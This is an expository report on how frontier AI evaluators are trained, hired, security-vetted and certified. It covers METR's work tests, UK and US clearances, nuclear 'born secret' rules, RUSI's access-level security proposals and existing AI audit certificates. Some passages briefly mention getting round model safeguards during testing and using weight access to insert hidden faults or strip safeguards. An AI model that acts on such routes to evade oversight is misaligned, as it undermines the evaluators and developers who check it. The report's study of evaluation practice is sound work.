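Other skills are harder to write down. Sterile technique in a laboratory is partly a physical skill, so a team running a trial with novices needs someone who has practised it. A feel for how models behave is harder to classify. In 2024, Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR researchers jokingly called their work "model psychology". One of them, Haoxing Du, said it sometimes felt like trying to understand the experience of being a language model. This feel for models could be an intuition that comes only from long practice, or a set of rules that nobody had yet worked out.

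The field's record so far favours the second explanation when the faults are already known, but it is weaker evidence about the ability to find new ones. A checklist would have prompted OpenAI's staff to look for deleted reasoning only if somebody had already noticed the problem.

### Training routes

The best-known course is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), an in-person programme in London that lasts about a month and publishes its curriculum free online. Its evaluations chapter teaches students to write a threat model, produce test questions with a language model's help, run the test in Inspect and build an agent. METR (2026) also uses Inspect, with its own software, Hawk, on top, so students can practise with a tool that professionals use.

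Working conditions are harder to reproduce. A student can test public models but will rarely get an unreleased one, or a version with its safeguards removed. Even professionals struggle to get enough access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Some now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, which probably leaves little time to teach a newcomer.

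METR has also offered a bounty for outside contributors. *Roles*, an older METR recruitment page, suggested that people try the bounty to see whether they liked the work, and said that METR might consider those who did especially well for a full-time job. This route into the job requires good work but no contacts or credentials.

### What employers look for

METR, a leading evaluator, advertised in 2026 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* to run models on tasks, check the results and explain them to companies and regulators. The job requires strong software engineering, working fast, and close attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts. METR does not ask for a degree or a certificate. It lists "research taste", meaning good intuitions about which analyses are worth running, as desirable but not essential.

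METR expects more of this judgement from senior staff. In an older advertisement for someone to lead the creation of evaluations, METR wanted a person who could weigh how informative a test would be against the effort of building and running it, and who could give well-calibrated estimates of how hard things are and how long they take. An interviewer can ask for such estimates but may not learn for months whether they were right.

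Experience matters more than credentials in METR's other technical roles too. In its 2026 advertisement for a cloud infrastructure engineer, METR required at least eight years of professional experience. Knowing more about language models than the average engineer was only a bonus, which makes sense if colleagues can supply that knowledge. In an older advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, METR asked for seven or more years of experience but accepted open-source projects or a portfolio as equivalent evidence. For a research post that included elicitation experiments, it wanted substantial experience with frontier models and a record of successful research.

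METR judges candidates for research roles mainly through work tests, in which they do a sample of the job. METR's *Careers* describes the whole process, though not every candidate goes through every stage:

- a coding test
- one or more take-home work tests
- technical interviews or assessments
- interviews about how the candidate behaves at work
- an in-person trial, typically of about two days

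METR pays for the work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions. A general posting from 2023 described a longer process, with one to three work tests and ideally a trial of one to four weeks. A month-long trial gives an employer more chance to see whether a candidate notices a fault that nobody planted, but few people with a job can take a month off for it.

Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that studies deception by AI models, took a similar approach in 2025. In its job advertisements, it described a take-home test and technical interviews that resembled the job, and suggested that applicants prepare by building evaluations in Inspect.

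Public employers have less freedom to ignore qualifications. When the European Commission recruited technology specialists for its AI Office in 2024, it used a staff grade that normally requires a university degree. Government posts may also require a security clearance. A degree requirement is easy to check and to defend to a rejected applicant, but a degree is weak evidence that someone can read a model transcript.

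### How well hiring tests predict performance

Psychologists test a hiring method by correlating candidates' scores with their later job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) re-examined decades of these studies. The second column below shows its average correlations.

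The third column converts each correlation r into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will perform better. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
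| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

Work samples had a much better reputation before this review. In an influential 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.54 between work samples and job performance, the highest of any method they covered. Employers only see how the people they hire perform, so researchers adjust the correlation to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much.

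On these figures, METR's reliance on work tests is reasonable but not obviously better than using a good knowledge test or a structured interview. An employer can gain by combining methods that measure different things, as METR does. Knowledge tests do about as well as any other method, which is encouraging for anyone designing a written certificate. However, even with a structured interview, an employer would rank the weaker of two candidates higher more than a third of the time.

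The studies mostly cover established occupations, where examiners know what competent people need to know and the required knowledge changes slowly. A test written for evaluators in 2024 might have asked about techniques that were obsolete by 2026. Supervisors' ratings may also be a poor measure of evaluators' skill. A supervisor can see whether a report arrived on time, but may never learn that a better tester would have got a higher score from the model.

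METR's two-day trial differs somewhat from the work samples in these studies because the candidate also works beside future colleagues. The trial may show how someone asks questions or reacts when a run goes wrong. It also gives assessors time to like or dislike the person, and unstructured impressions predict performance poorly. METR's hiring page does not explain how assessors score the trial, and there seem to be no published figures on how well it predicts later work.

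### How fast the skills age

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between, but the corrections alone cannot explain such a rise.

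Tier 4 lasted about 14 months. An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISC2 revises the exam outline for CISSP, a widely held cybersecurity certificate, about every three years. An elicitation exam needs tasks that a model solves with a good harness and fails with a bad one. If examiners had chosen Tier 4 problems in 2025 and let candidates use the latest model, almost any competent set-up might have passed by late 2026.

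METR's time-horizon measure has aged in a similar way. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was double that for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

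In its 2026 advertisement for people to run evaluations, METR described the measure as close to saturation and said it expected to have a successor running within 6 to 18 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

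The pace of AI progress may be increasing. A METR investigation at Anthropic, summarised in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

Replacing an old test can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, with serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He said one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Examiners who wanted realistic cyber tasks that candidates could not look up would face a similar problem.

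Evaluators can remain competent after a benchmark they ran is saturated, but some of their knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Tools change quickly. METR's older advertisement for a software engineer lists Vivaria and several in-house programs that worked with it, while the 2026 infrastructure role involves Inspect and Hawk. An engineer could probably switch from the old tools to the new ones in weeks. Knowledge of what models can do goes out of date almost as fast, and mistakes about it are more dangerous, as the AI Security Institute found when it kept allowing open internet access after models had improved.

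Statistical skills go out of date slowly. The Wilson interval, which suits a small number of runs, dates from 1927. Checking whether a low score came from a refusal or a broken tool will also remain useful as long as both can happen, although the signs of each may change.

### The supply of evaluators

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to Time, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

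METR's funding has grown much faster. CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from 8 employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

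Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says the constraint is a shortage of talent rather than money. METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Some of the shortage may be because METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. It also competes for engineers with the AI companies it evaluates.

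Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money. He was talking about the whole field, where evaluators need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they test. METR could have more money than it can spend well while a smaller group cannot afford to train anyone.

Demand for evaluators is rising. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic has arranged for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Large consulting firms may be able to supply evaluators faster than nonprofits can, but their clients then depend on the firms' judgement of who is competent.

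A strict credential could make the shortage of evaluators worse. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warned in 2024 that narrow or demanding credentials might artificially limit the supply of evaluators. It also warned that lower standards would increase the number of auditors but make audits worse. Its report covered AI auditing in general, but a limited supply is a more serious concern for frontier evaluation, where excluding a few dozen people could remove a large share of those able to do the work.

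Requiring independence reduces the pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with AI company staff during their careers. A regulator that disqualified everyone with such ties would lose many of the people most likely to pass a work test.

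## Security vetting and clearances

Some evaluation jobs require both technical skill and government security vetting, which checks whether a person can be trusted with sensitive information. The government grants a clearance to people who pass. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a scientist to test specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. Candidates had to complete a take-home exercise and a technical interview. The advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, also required the successful candidate to pass two levels of vetting.

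### What these evaluators see

Governments and companies vet people who test AI models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, partly because a good test can produce something dangerous. If a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more harmful, the explanation is in the transcript. Even if the model fails, the expert who wrote the marking scheme has a written copy of the correct answer.

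The model is sensitive too. A tester may have access to an unreleased version that a competitor or a hostile state would like to steal. If that version has no safeguards, the tester could also ask it for help with something outside the test. The threat model may also draw on intelligence about the aims of particular groups, which a government will show only to people with a clearance.

Many evaluators never need a clearance, even for biological tests, but the need grows as the questions get closer to a real weapon.

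### Vetting in the UK

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the government's guide for applicants, explains that they need a sponsor, usually their employer, to confirm that the role requires clearance. The sponsor first checks the person's identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. The applicant then fills in a security questionnaire, and UK Security Vetting, the main government provider of clearances, compares the answers with official records.

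The two clearance levels that matter most for evaluators are Security Check (SC), which allows regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting (DV), which allows regular access to TOP SECRET material. According to *National security vetting*, the official description of the levels, both involve checks of criminal records, credit history and Security Service (MI5) records. Officials interview SC applicants only in exceptional cases. They interview every DV applicant, review the applicant's finances in full and interview referees.

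The DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers the applicant's family, money, past drug use, political views, foreign travel and hobbies. The interviewer is trying to find out whether the applicant is loyal, honest and reliable, and whether anyone could bribe or blackmail them. An embarrassing past will not usually prevent a clearance, but lying about it can. Staff and contractors who are refused can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel. Job applicants without an offer have no right of appeal.

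The government must formally review a Security Check (SC) clearance after ten years, or seven for some contractors, and a Developed Vetting (DV) clearance after seven. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance for clearance holders, calls vetting a "snapshot" and says employers should keep checking that their confidence in the person is justified.

### Vetting in the United States

The American process has similar steps. A federal agency, or a company that needs access for classified work, sponsors the applicant. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire (for decades, Standard Form 86) about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, financial problems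 and past mishandling of information. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals, but has been moving to continuous automated checks of criminal, financial and other records.

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, grants its own clearances. Its Q clearance requires the same depth of investigation as Top Secret and also covers nuclear weapons information.

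| Clearance | Highest regular access | Interview with the applicant | Nationality or residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK SC | SECRET | Only in exceptional cases | Usually two to five years' recent UK residence, depending on the AISI page |
| UK DV | TOP SECRET | Always | Five of the last ten years, or about ten years, depending on the AISI page |
| US Secret | Secret | Usually only to resolve concerns | US citizenship |
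| US Top Secret | Top Secret | Always | US citizenship |
| US Energy Department Q | Top Secret, including nuclear weapons data | Always | US citizenship |

US agencies can make a narrow exception for a foreigner with special expertise. They can grant limited access to classified information for a particular project if they can investigate the last ten years of the person's life, and if the US could release information at that level to the person's country.

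### Residence rules and waiting times

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Hiring for its chemical and biological team is much more restricted. The team's *Expression of Interest* makes every appointment conditional on Developed Vetting (DV) and requires five years of UK residence in the last ten. According to the advertisement for the biological-models scientist, however, DV usually requires around ten years of residence. A foreign virologist who has lived in Britain for six years would therefore seem eligible under the *Expression of Interest*, but the advertisement makes that doubtful.

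Another job on the team, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, was open only to UK nationals. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told applicants for a cyber research post to state their nationality at birth as well as their current one, because the post required eligibility for DV.

The UK government does not publish how long vetting takes on average. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives the targets as 85% of SC clearances within 25 days and 85% of DV clearances within 95 days. It reports that 72% of SC clearances took longer than 25 days in 2022–23. The DV backlog had reached 14,600 cases in June 2022, about 9,900 more than UK Security Vetting would have expected had it met its targets.

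Performance has apparently improved. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2025) said the service was meeting all its targets. But Jarvis (2025) gave no average times when asked for them in *Vetting*. In April 2026, asked about the longest waits, Jarvis (2026) said in *Defence* that detailed figures could prejudice national security. Without those figures, nobody outside government can tell how long the slowest cases take, and those cases may well include scientists who have lived in several countries.

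The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* reports that 75% of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days, but does not specify the clearance level. Applicants cause some of the delay. UK Security Vetting's *Security Clearance Applicant eBook v2* reports that 80% of applications arrive with missing or incorrect data.

Australia, a close ally of Britain, publishes its average waiting times for clearances, so it does not consider them too sensitive to release. In November 2026, the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) reported that Negative Vetting 1, its clearance for SECRET material, had taken an average of 70 days over the previous 12 months, which matched its target.

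In the United States, a 2004 law set a goal of deciding 90% of security clearance applications in an average of 60 days. Agencies have often missed this goal, especially for Top Secret clearances.

### Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge

Most American secrets become classified when an official decides that their release would harm national security. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering even information that a private person works out without ever seeing a classified document.

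Suppose a private evaluator wants to know whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. Questions based on declassified physics are legal but may test little more than textbook knowledge. A realistic question needs a detail that stops real weapon designers, which an evaluator without clearance cannot lawfully obtain. If the evaluator works out the detail independently, the question may be Restricted Data. The model's answer may be too, in which case the evaluator has a classified document on an ordinary computer. The evaluator also cannot mark the answer, because the reference solution is secret.

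The courts have never settled how far this rule can go. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An evaluator might therefore win in court, but few would want a testing programme to depend on that.

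Anthropic avoids the problem by leaving tests of nuclear and radiological risk to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, says the company did not run its own evaluations of these risks. NNSA evaluated the models and gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

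This gives the questions to people who know the answers, which no private arrangement could do. But Anthropic's engineers, who know most about getting the model to perform well, could not read the questions. NNSA's specialists know weapons, though outsiders cannot tell how well they handled prompts, tools or token budgets. If a poor harness made the model do badly, Anthropic might see only a reassuring summary.

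The partnership also produced a tool that uncleared people can use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology and lets through harmless ones about subjects such as energy or medicine. NNSA had written a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model could contribute to a dangerous conversation.

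### Combining agencies' knowledge

AI expertise and weapons expertise are usually in different parts of government. In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring them together. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to chair it. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health.

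Such a taskforce lets model testers work with people who already have both the clearance and the subject knowledge, instead of waiting for new staff to get through vetting. Outsiders have little evidence of how well it works. The Center had stopped publishing research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US has a narrower form of vetting for laboratory workers that might suit some evaluators who work on biology better than a full clearance. Anyone who wants access to "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, must pass a security risk assessment. The laboratory names the person, the person submits a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and other databases. The law bars several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of a serious crime, and most nationals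 of countries the US designates as state sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years.

Applicants do not have a wide-ranging interview about their lives, and most foreign scientists remain eligible. The regulations also require people who handle these agents to have suitable education, training or experience. The FBI does not assess these qualifications, so even here the government treats trust and competence separately.

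The assessment is required for physical access to the pathogen, but not for reading a model's answers about it. A government could extend the assessment to evaluators, but this would do little to stop a determined spy with a clean record.

### What companies use instead

Private evaluators mostly work without government clearances. An AI company can check their identities and references, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. It cannot search MI5's records, so its checks are less likely than government vetting to catch someone who works for a foreign intelligence service.

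Trusted-access programmes apply this kind of check to users. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, discusses OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Under this programme, launched in February 2026, OpenAI vets cybersecurity researchers and gives those it accepts more permissive versions of its models, so that they meet fewer refusals when looking for weaknesses to fix.

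Such a programme could keep an evaluator from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. But it was built for defenders, and Hurel and colleagues point out that it does not cover other evaluations, such as tests of biological capabilities. A "more permissive" model may also still refuse some requests, and a worst-case test needs a model that never refuses. The company also decides whom to trust, so an evaluator who expects to criticise it depends on its goodwill.

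Another approach is to rely less on trusting evaluators and more on controlling what they can take away. An evaluator can work at the developer's office, on its machines, and leave with only agreed notes. A secure enclave offers similar control remotely, using protected hardware that runs the evaluator's tests on the model but does not let anyone copy the model out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered on-site evaluation the best format but not feasible at the time. METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that visits by a few people are now possible, although METR went there to investigate an incident, not to test a model.

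Evaluators can split a test so that few people see the dangerous part. A cleared biologist might write the questions and read the answers, while an engineer builds the harness using harmless practice tasks. The engineer would see only whether each run finished and its score. This lets a team use engineers who cannot get a clearance.

Engineers find many faults by reading transcripts. If a model keeps getting an answer wrong because the harness cuts off its instructions, an engineer might recognise the cause, while the biologist might think the model doesn't know the biology. A split test therefore needs either someone with clearance who understands models, or harmless practice tasks close enough to the real ones to expose the same faults.

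### RUSI's proposals

Hurel and colleagues want AI companies and evaluators to match security controls to the access that each test requires. They worked from three workshops held in late 2025 and consultations with individual specialists, 39 people in all. They use three levels of access, which they take from earlier research:

| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Can send prompts and read the outputs, with only basic documentation |
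| AL2 (grey-box) | Can also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of output words, and may be able to fine-tune the model |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the developer's internal findings |

A matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each of eight dangers, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accidental leaks. Permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest overall, because someone could use it to insert a hidden fault or remove safeguards. Sending prompts is among the least risky, though it rates high for getting round safeguards, which evaluators are often asked to try.

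The proposed controls include screening evaluators' staff, setting their access by clearance or by the scope of the test, logging sessions, running sensitive work in secure enclaves, and making passwords expire automatically. A company would also check an evaluator's security before granting access. Hurel and colleagues suggest that the field agree on terms for levels of access, agree on how to grant, monitor and withdraw access, and update the scheme as companies share information about incidents.

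Tying security controls to the level of access would improve on current practice, in which companies decide case by case. An evaluator who only sends prompts would not have to meet the conditions set for someone who can alter the weights. Shared rules could also save a small nonprofit from negotiating its security arrangements separately with every company.

However, the evidence behind the ratings is thin. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples, such as the theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot, did not involve evaluators. A closer example is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which happened after Meta had distributed it to approved researchers. Nobody has measured how often evaluators cause these harms, but a company that wanted to keep evaluators out could still cite the matrix.

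Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops. That does not make the proposals wrong, and according to the disclaimer the views are not necessarily Google's, but several of the suggested contract terms favour developers. One would prohibit "distillation-style" logging, the mass collection of outputs that could help train a copy of the model. Evaluators also need to keep many outputs to check for cheating and broken tools, so a loosely worded ban could prevent a proper analysis.

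The report also does not define "sufficient access", the standard in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It gives more detail on how to protect a model from evaluators than on what evaluators can demand. Any agreement based on it would need to set a minimum level of access as well as a maximum. Otherwise, a company could comply with every control and still allow too little access for a useful test.

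### The costs

Too few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and vetting rules out some of them. AISI's chemical and biological team needs scientists who understand both models and dangerous biology, but it must reject those who have not lived in Britain long enough. The US citizenship rule excludes even more people. The loss may be hard to see because people who have the wrong nationality or moved recently don't apply.

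Clearance delays matter even when the vetting service meets its targets. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, and a DV clearance can take 95 days without counting as late. If a model does something unexpected in a test of nerve-agent chemistry, the evaluator cannot get a new specialist cleared before the model is released. An institute therefore has to guess months ahead which expertise it will need and keep cleared specialists available.

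Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the evaluators' work. A later review found the errors in FrontierMath, and Google's security researchers showed that Meta's tests had understated how well language models could exploit memory errors. Only a small cleared group can check the nuclear tests in this way. To reduce this problem, a government could have a second cleared team repeat some tests. It could also publish details that would not help a weapon maker, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and the share of refusals, so that outsiders could at least judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

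For nuclear weapons these drawbacks are hard to avoid, because realistic testing requires clearances. The case for clearances is weaker in cyber and much of biology, where private researchers already write good tests from unclassified knowledge. A team could require clearances only for people who see classified intelligence or the most hazardous answers, and give everyone else ordinary background checks.

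### Trustworthiness and skill

Officials who grant a clearance look for debts, lies, divided loyalties and openings for blackmail. They do not assess whether the applicant can test a model, so a person could pass DV without knowing how models work. An excellent evaluator could also be refused because of unexplained money. AISI therefore tests skill separately, with its take-home exercise and technical interview.

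According to the guide for applicants, a security clearance does not guarantee future reliability. A clearance offers even less protection against honest mistakes, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

A customer or regulator could easily mistake an evaluator's security clearance for a mark of quality, especially when the evaluator's results are secret and there is little other evidence to judge by. A clearance is also a poor professional credential because it belongs to the sponsor. A virologist who leaves AISI for a nonprofit keeps her skills, but she can't work on the same material until she finds a new sponsor with a role that requires clearance.

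## Examinations and certificates for individuals

A professional certificate belongs to the person who earns it, so it would be more portable than a security clearance or a good result in METR's work tests, which another employer may never see. But the best-known AI certificates are for people who audit or govern AI, and their syllabuses contain little about testing frontier models.

### How a sound certificate is built

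ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people, and ISO (2026) published its third edition in March. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's national accreditation board, gives welding and installing gas appliances as typical uses. The standard sets out how a certifier should determine what a welder or an AI evaluator should know and examine people on it, but does not list that knowledge itself.

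The draft ISO (2025) circulated before the final edition defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Under this definition, a candidate who knows what elicitation is but cannot do it would not count as competent. According to slides by PJLA (2026), a US accreditation body, the new edition leaves the core rules for designing a certificate unchanged.

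The certifier starts with a job analysis, which lists the tasks and the competence each requires. For an elicitation specialist, one task might be to find out why a run failed, which requires telling a refusal from a lack of ability. Experts have to take part, and no interested group may dominate. For frontier evaluation, that would mean balancing AI companies, evaluators, regulators and the people who rely on the results.

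An examination plan then gives each subject a share of the marks. If diagnosing failed runs is half the job but only 5% of the marks, people who can't do it will pass. Experts write questions to fit the plan. Certifiers often try out new questions by mixing them into a real exam without counting them towards the score. Different versions of the exam have to be equally hard, or the pass mark has to allow for the difference.

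Under the draft, a certifier may also sell training, but this counts as a threat to impartiality. The certifier can't suggest that its own course makes the exam easier, and whoever decides whether to certify a candidate can't have trained or examined that person. These rules would be awkward in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people able to write the exam often also teach the subject.

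Certificates also need renewing. INAB says certificates under the previous edition last three years. In the draft, ISO requires certifiers to justify the time between renewals by considering, among other things, changes in technology, the maturity of the field and the harm an incompetent person could do. All three are reasons for frontier evaluators to renew often.

### Setting a pass mark

A common way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. First, judges who know the job agree on a description of a candidate who is only just competent. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question, which is the score this candidate could expect.

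Suppose three judges consider five short-answer questions, worth one mark each:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the standard error of a score of 60 out of 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Notice that answers in groups of three are not independent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge in a transcript | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
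| Find that a harness is deleting the model's reasoning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Explain what ten failures in ten runs show | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Expected score** | **2.9** | **3.5** | **2.6** | **3.0** |

The pass mark is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Judge B alone would have set it at 70% and Judge C at 52%. With only three judges, the standard error of the pass mark is about 5 percentage points, so certifiers use more than three. They also often let the judges discuss their estimates and see how real candidates did before deciding.

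The estimates can go out of date. Once the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness became widely known, a barely competent evaluator might have had a 90% chance of spotting a similar one. Changing the average estimate for that question from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the pass mark to 72%. If the certifier kept the old mark, the same exam would become easier to pass.

The method also relies on judges being able to picture a candidate who is just good enough to pass. Experienced welding examiners have seen many borderline candidates, but few people can have seen many borderline evaluators of frontier models, so judges' estimates would probably vary more in an exam for evaluators.

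### The certificates on offer

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security staff, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. It costs $459 for members and $599 for everyone else. To keep different versions comparable, ISACA converts each result to a scale from 200 to 800 and sets the pass mark at 450. The syllabus lists 23 tasks. Most are about how an organisation manages AI, such as its policies, suppliers and incident handling, and none is to run a test on a model and get its best performance.

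Candidates for ISACA's AI auditing certificate must already be auditors or accountants. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists the qualifications it accepts, starting with its own certificate for information systems auditors. A METR researcher with years of experience in elicitation would have to earn one of these qualifications before applying. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US occupational database, reports that holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without another exam.

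The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance. Its study guide, *Certified AI Governance Professional* (2026), describes a three-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and recommends at least 30 hours of study. The exam covers the principles of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. In one sample question, candidates must identify the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. Someone who passes should know which tests a company ought to commission, but may not know how to run them.

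Neither certificate appears to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. ISACA lists four of its other certificates as accredited, and IAPP's *Candidate Handbook* confirms that its AI governance certificate is not. This is a mild criticism, because both associations have accredited exams in other subjects and may use similar methods for these two. Accreditation would also not change the syllabus.

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems, certifies auditors through a series of exams. Its course on the EU's AI Act teaches its audit criteria for that law one by one. This suits an audit, where the requirements are set beforehand, but an evaluator trying to find out what a new model can do has no such list. IEEE, the engineering association, has a comparable certificate that requires relevant work experience, a course and an exam, and holders must renew it after three years.

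Security testing has a stronger tradition of practical exams. In the best-known one, OffSec's OSCP, candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report. The SecOps Group offers a shorter exam, the Certified AI/ML Pentester, in which candidates have about four hours to attack applications that contain AI models and collect flags. Getting round a model's safeguards is part of elicitation, but a candidate can do it without knowing how to measure the model's capabilities afterwards.

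| Certificate | Elicitation | Engineering | Threat expertise | Statistics | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | None | Testing techniques, from an auditor's point of view | Threats to an organisation's AI systems | Audit sampling and data analytics | 90 multiple-choice questions |
| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | None | Oversight of training and testing | General and legal risks of AI | Not a separate subject | 100 multiple-choice questions |
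| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Not a focus | Not a focus | Risks that the audit criteria cover | Not a focus | A series of exams |
| The SecOps Group's AI/ML Pentester | Getting round safeguards | Not a focus | Attacks on AI applications | None | Practical, about four hours |

None of the four certificates covers biological or chemical threats, or requires candidates to build a sandbox, choose a token budget or report the uncertainty in a model's score. They may still serve their intended purposes, and a company that needs someone to check its AI policies could reasonably ask for one of the first three.

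### Attempts to create a profession

A group of researchers and auditors launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in December 2023. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the association planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certificate. One of its main principles was that auditors should answer to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine.

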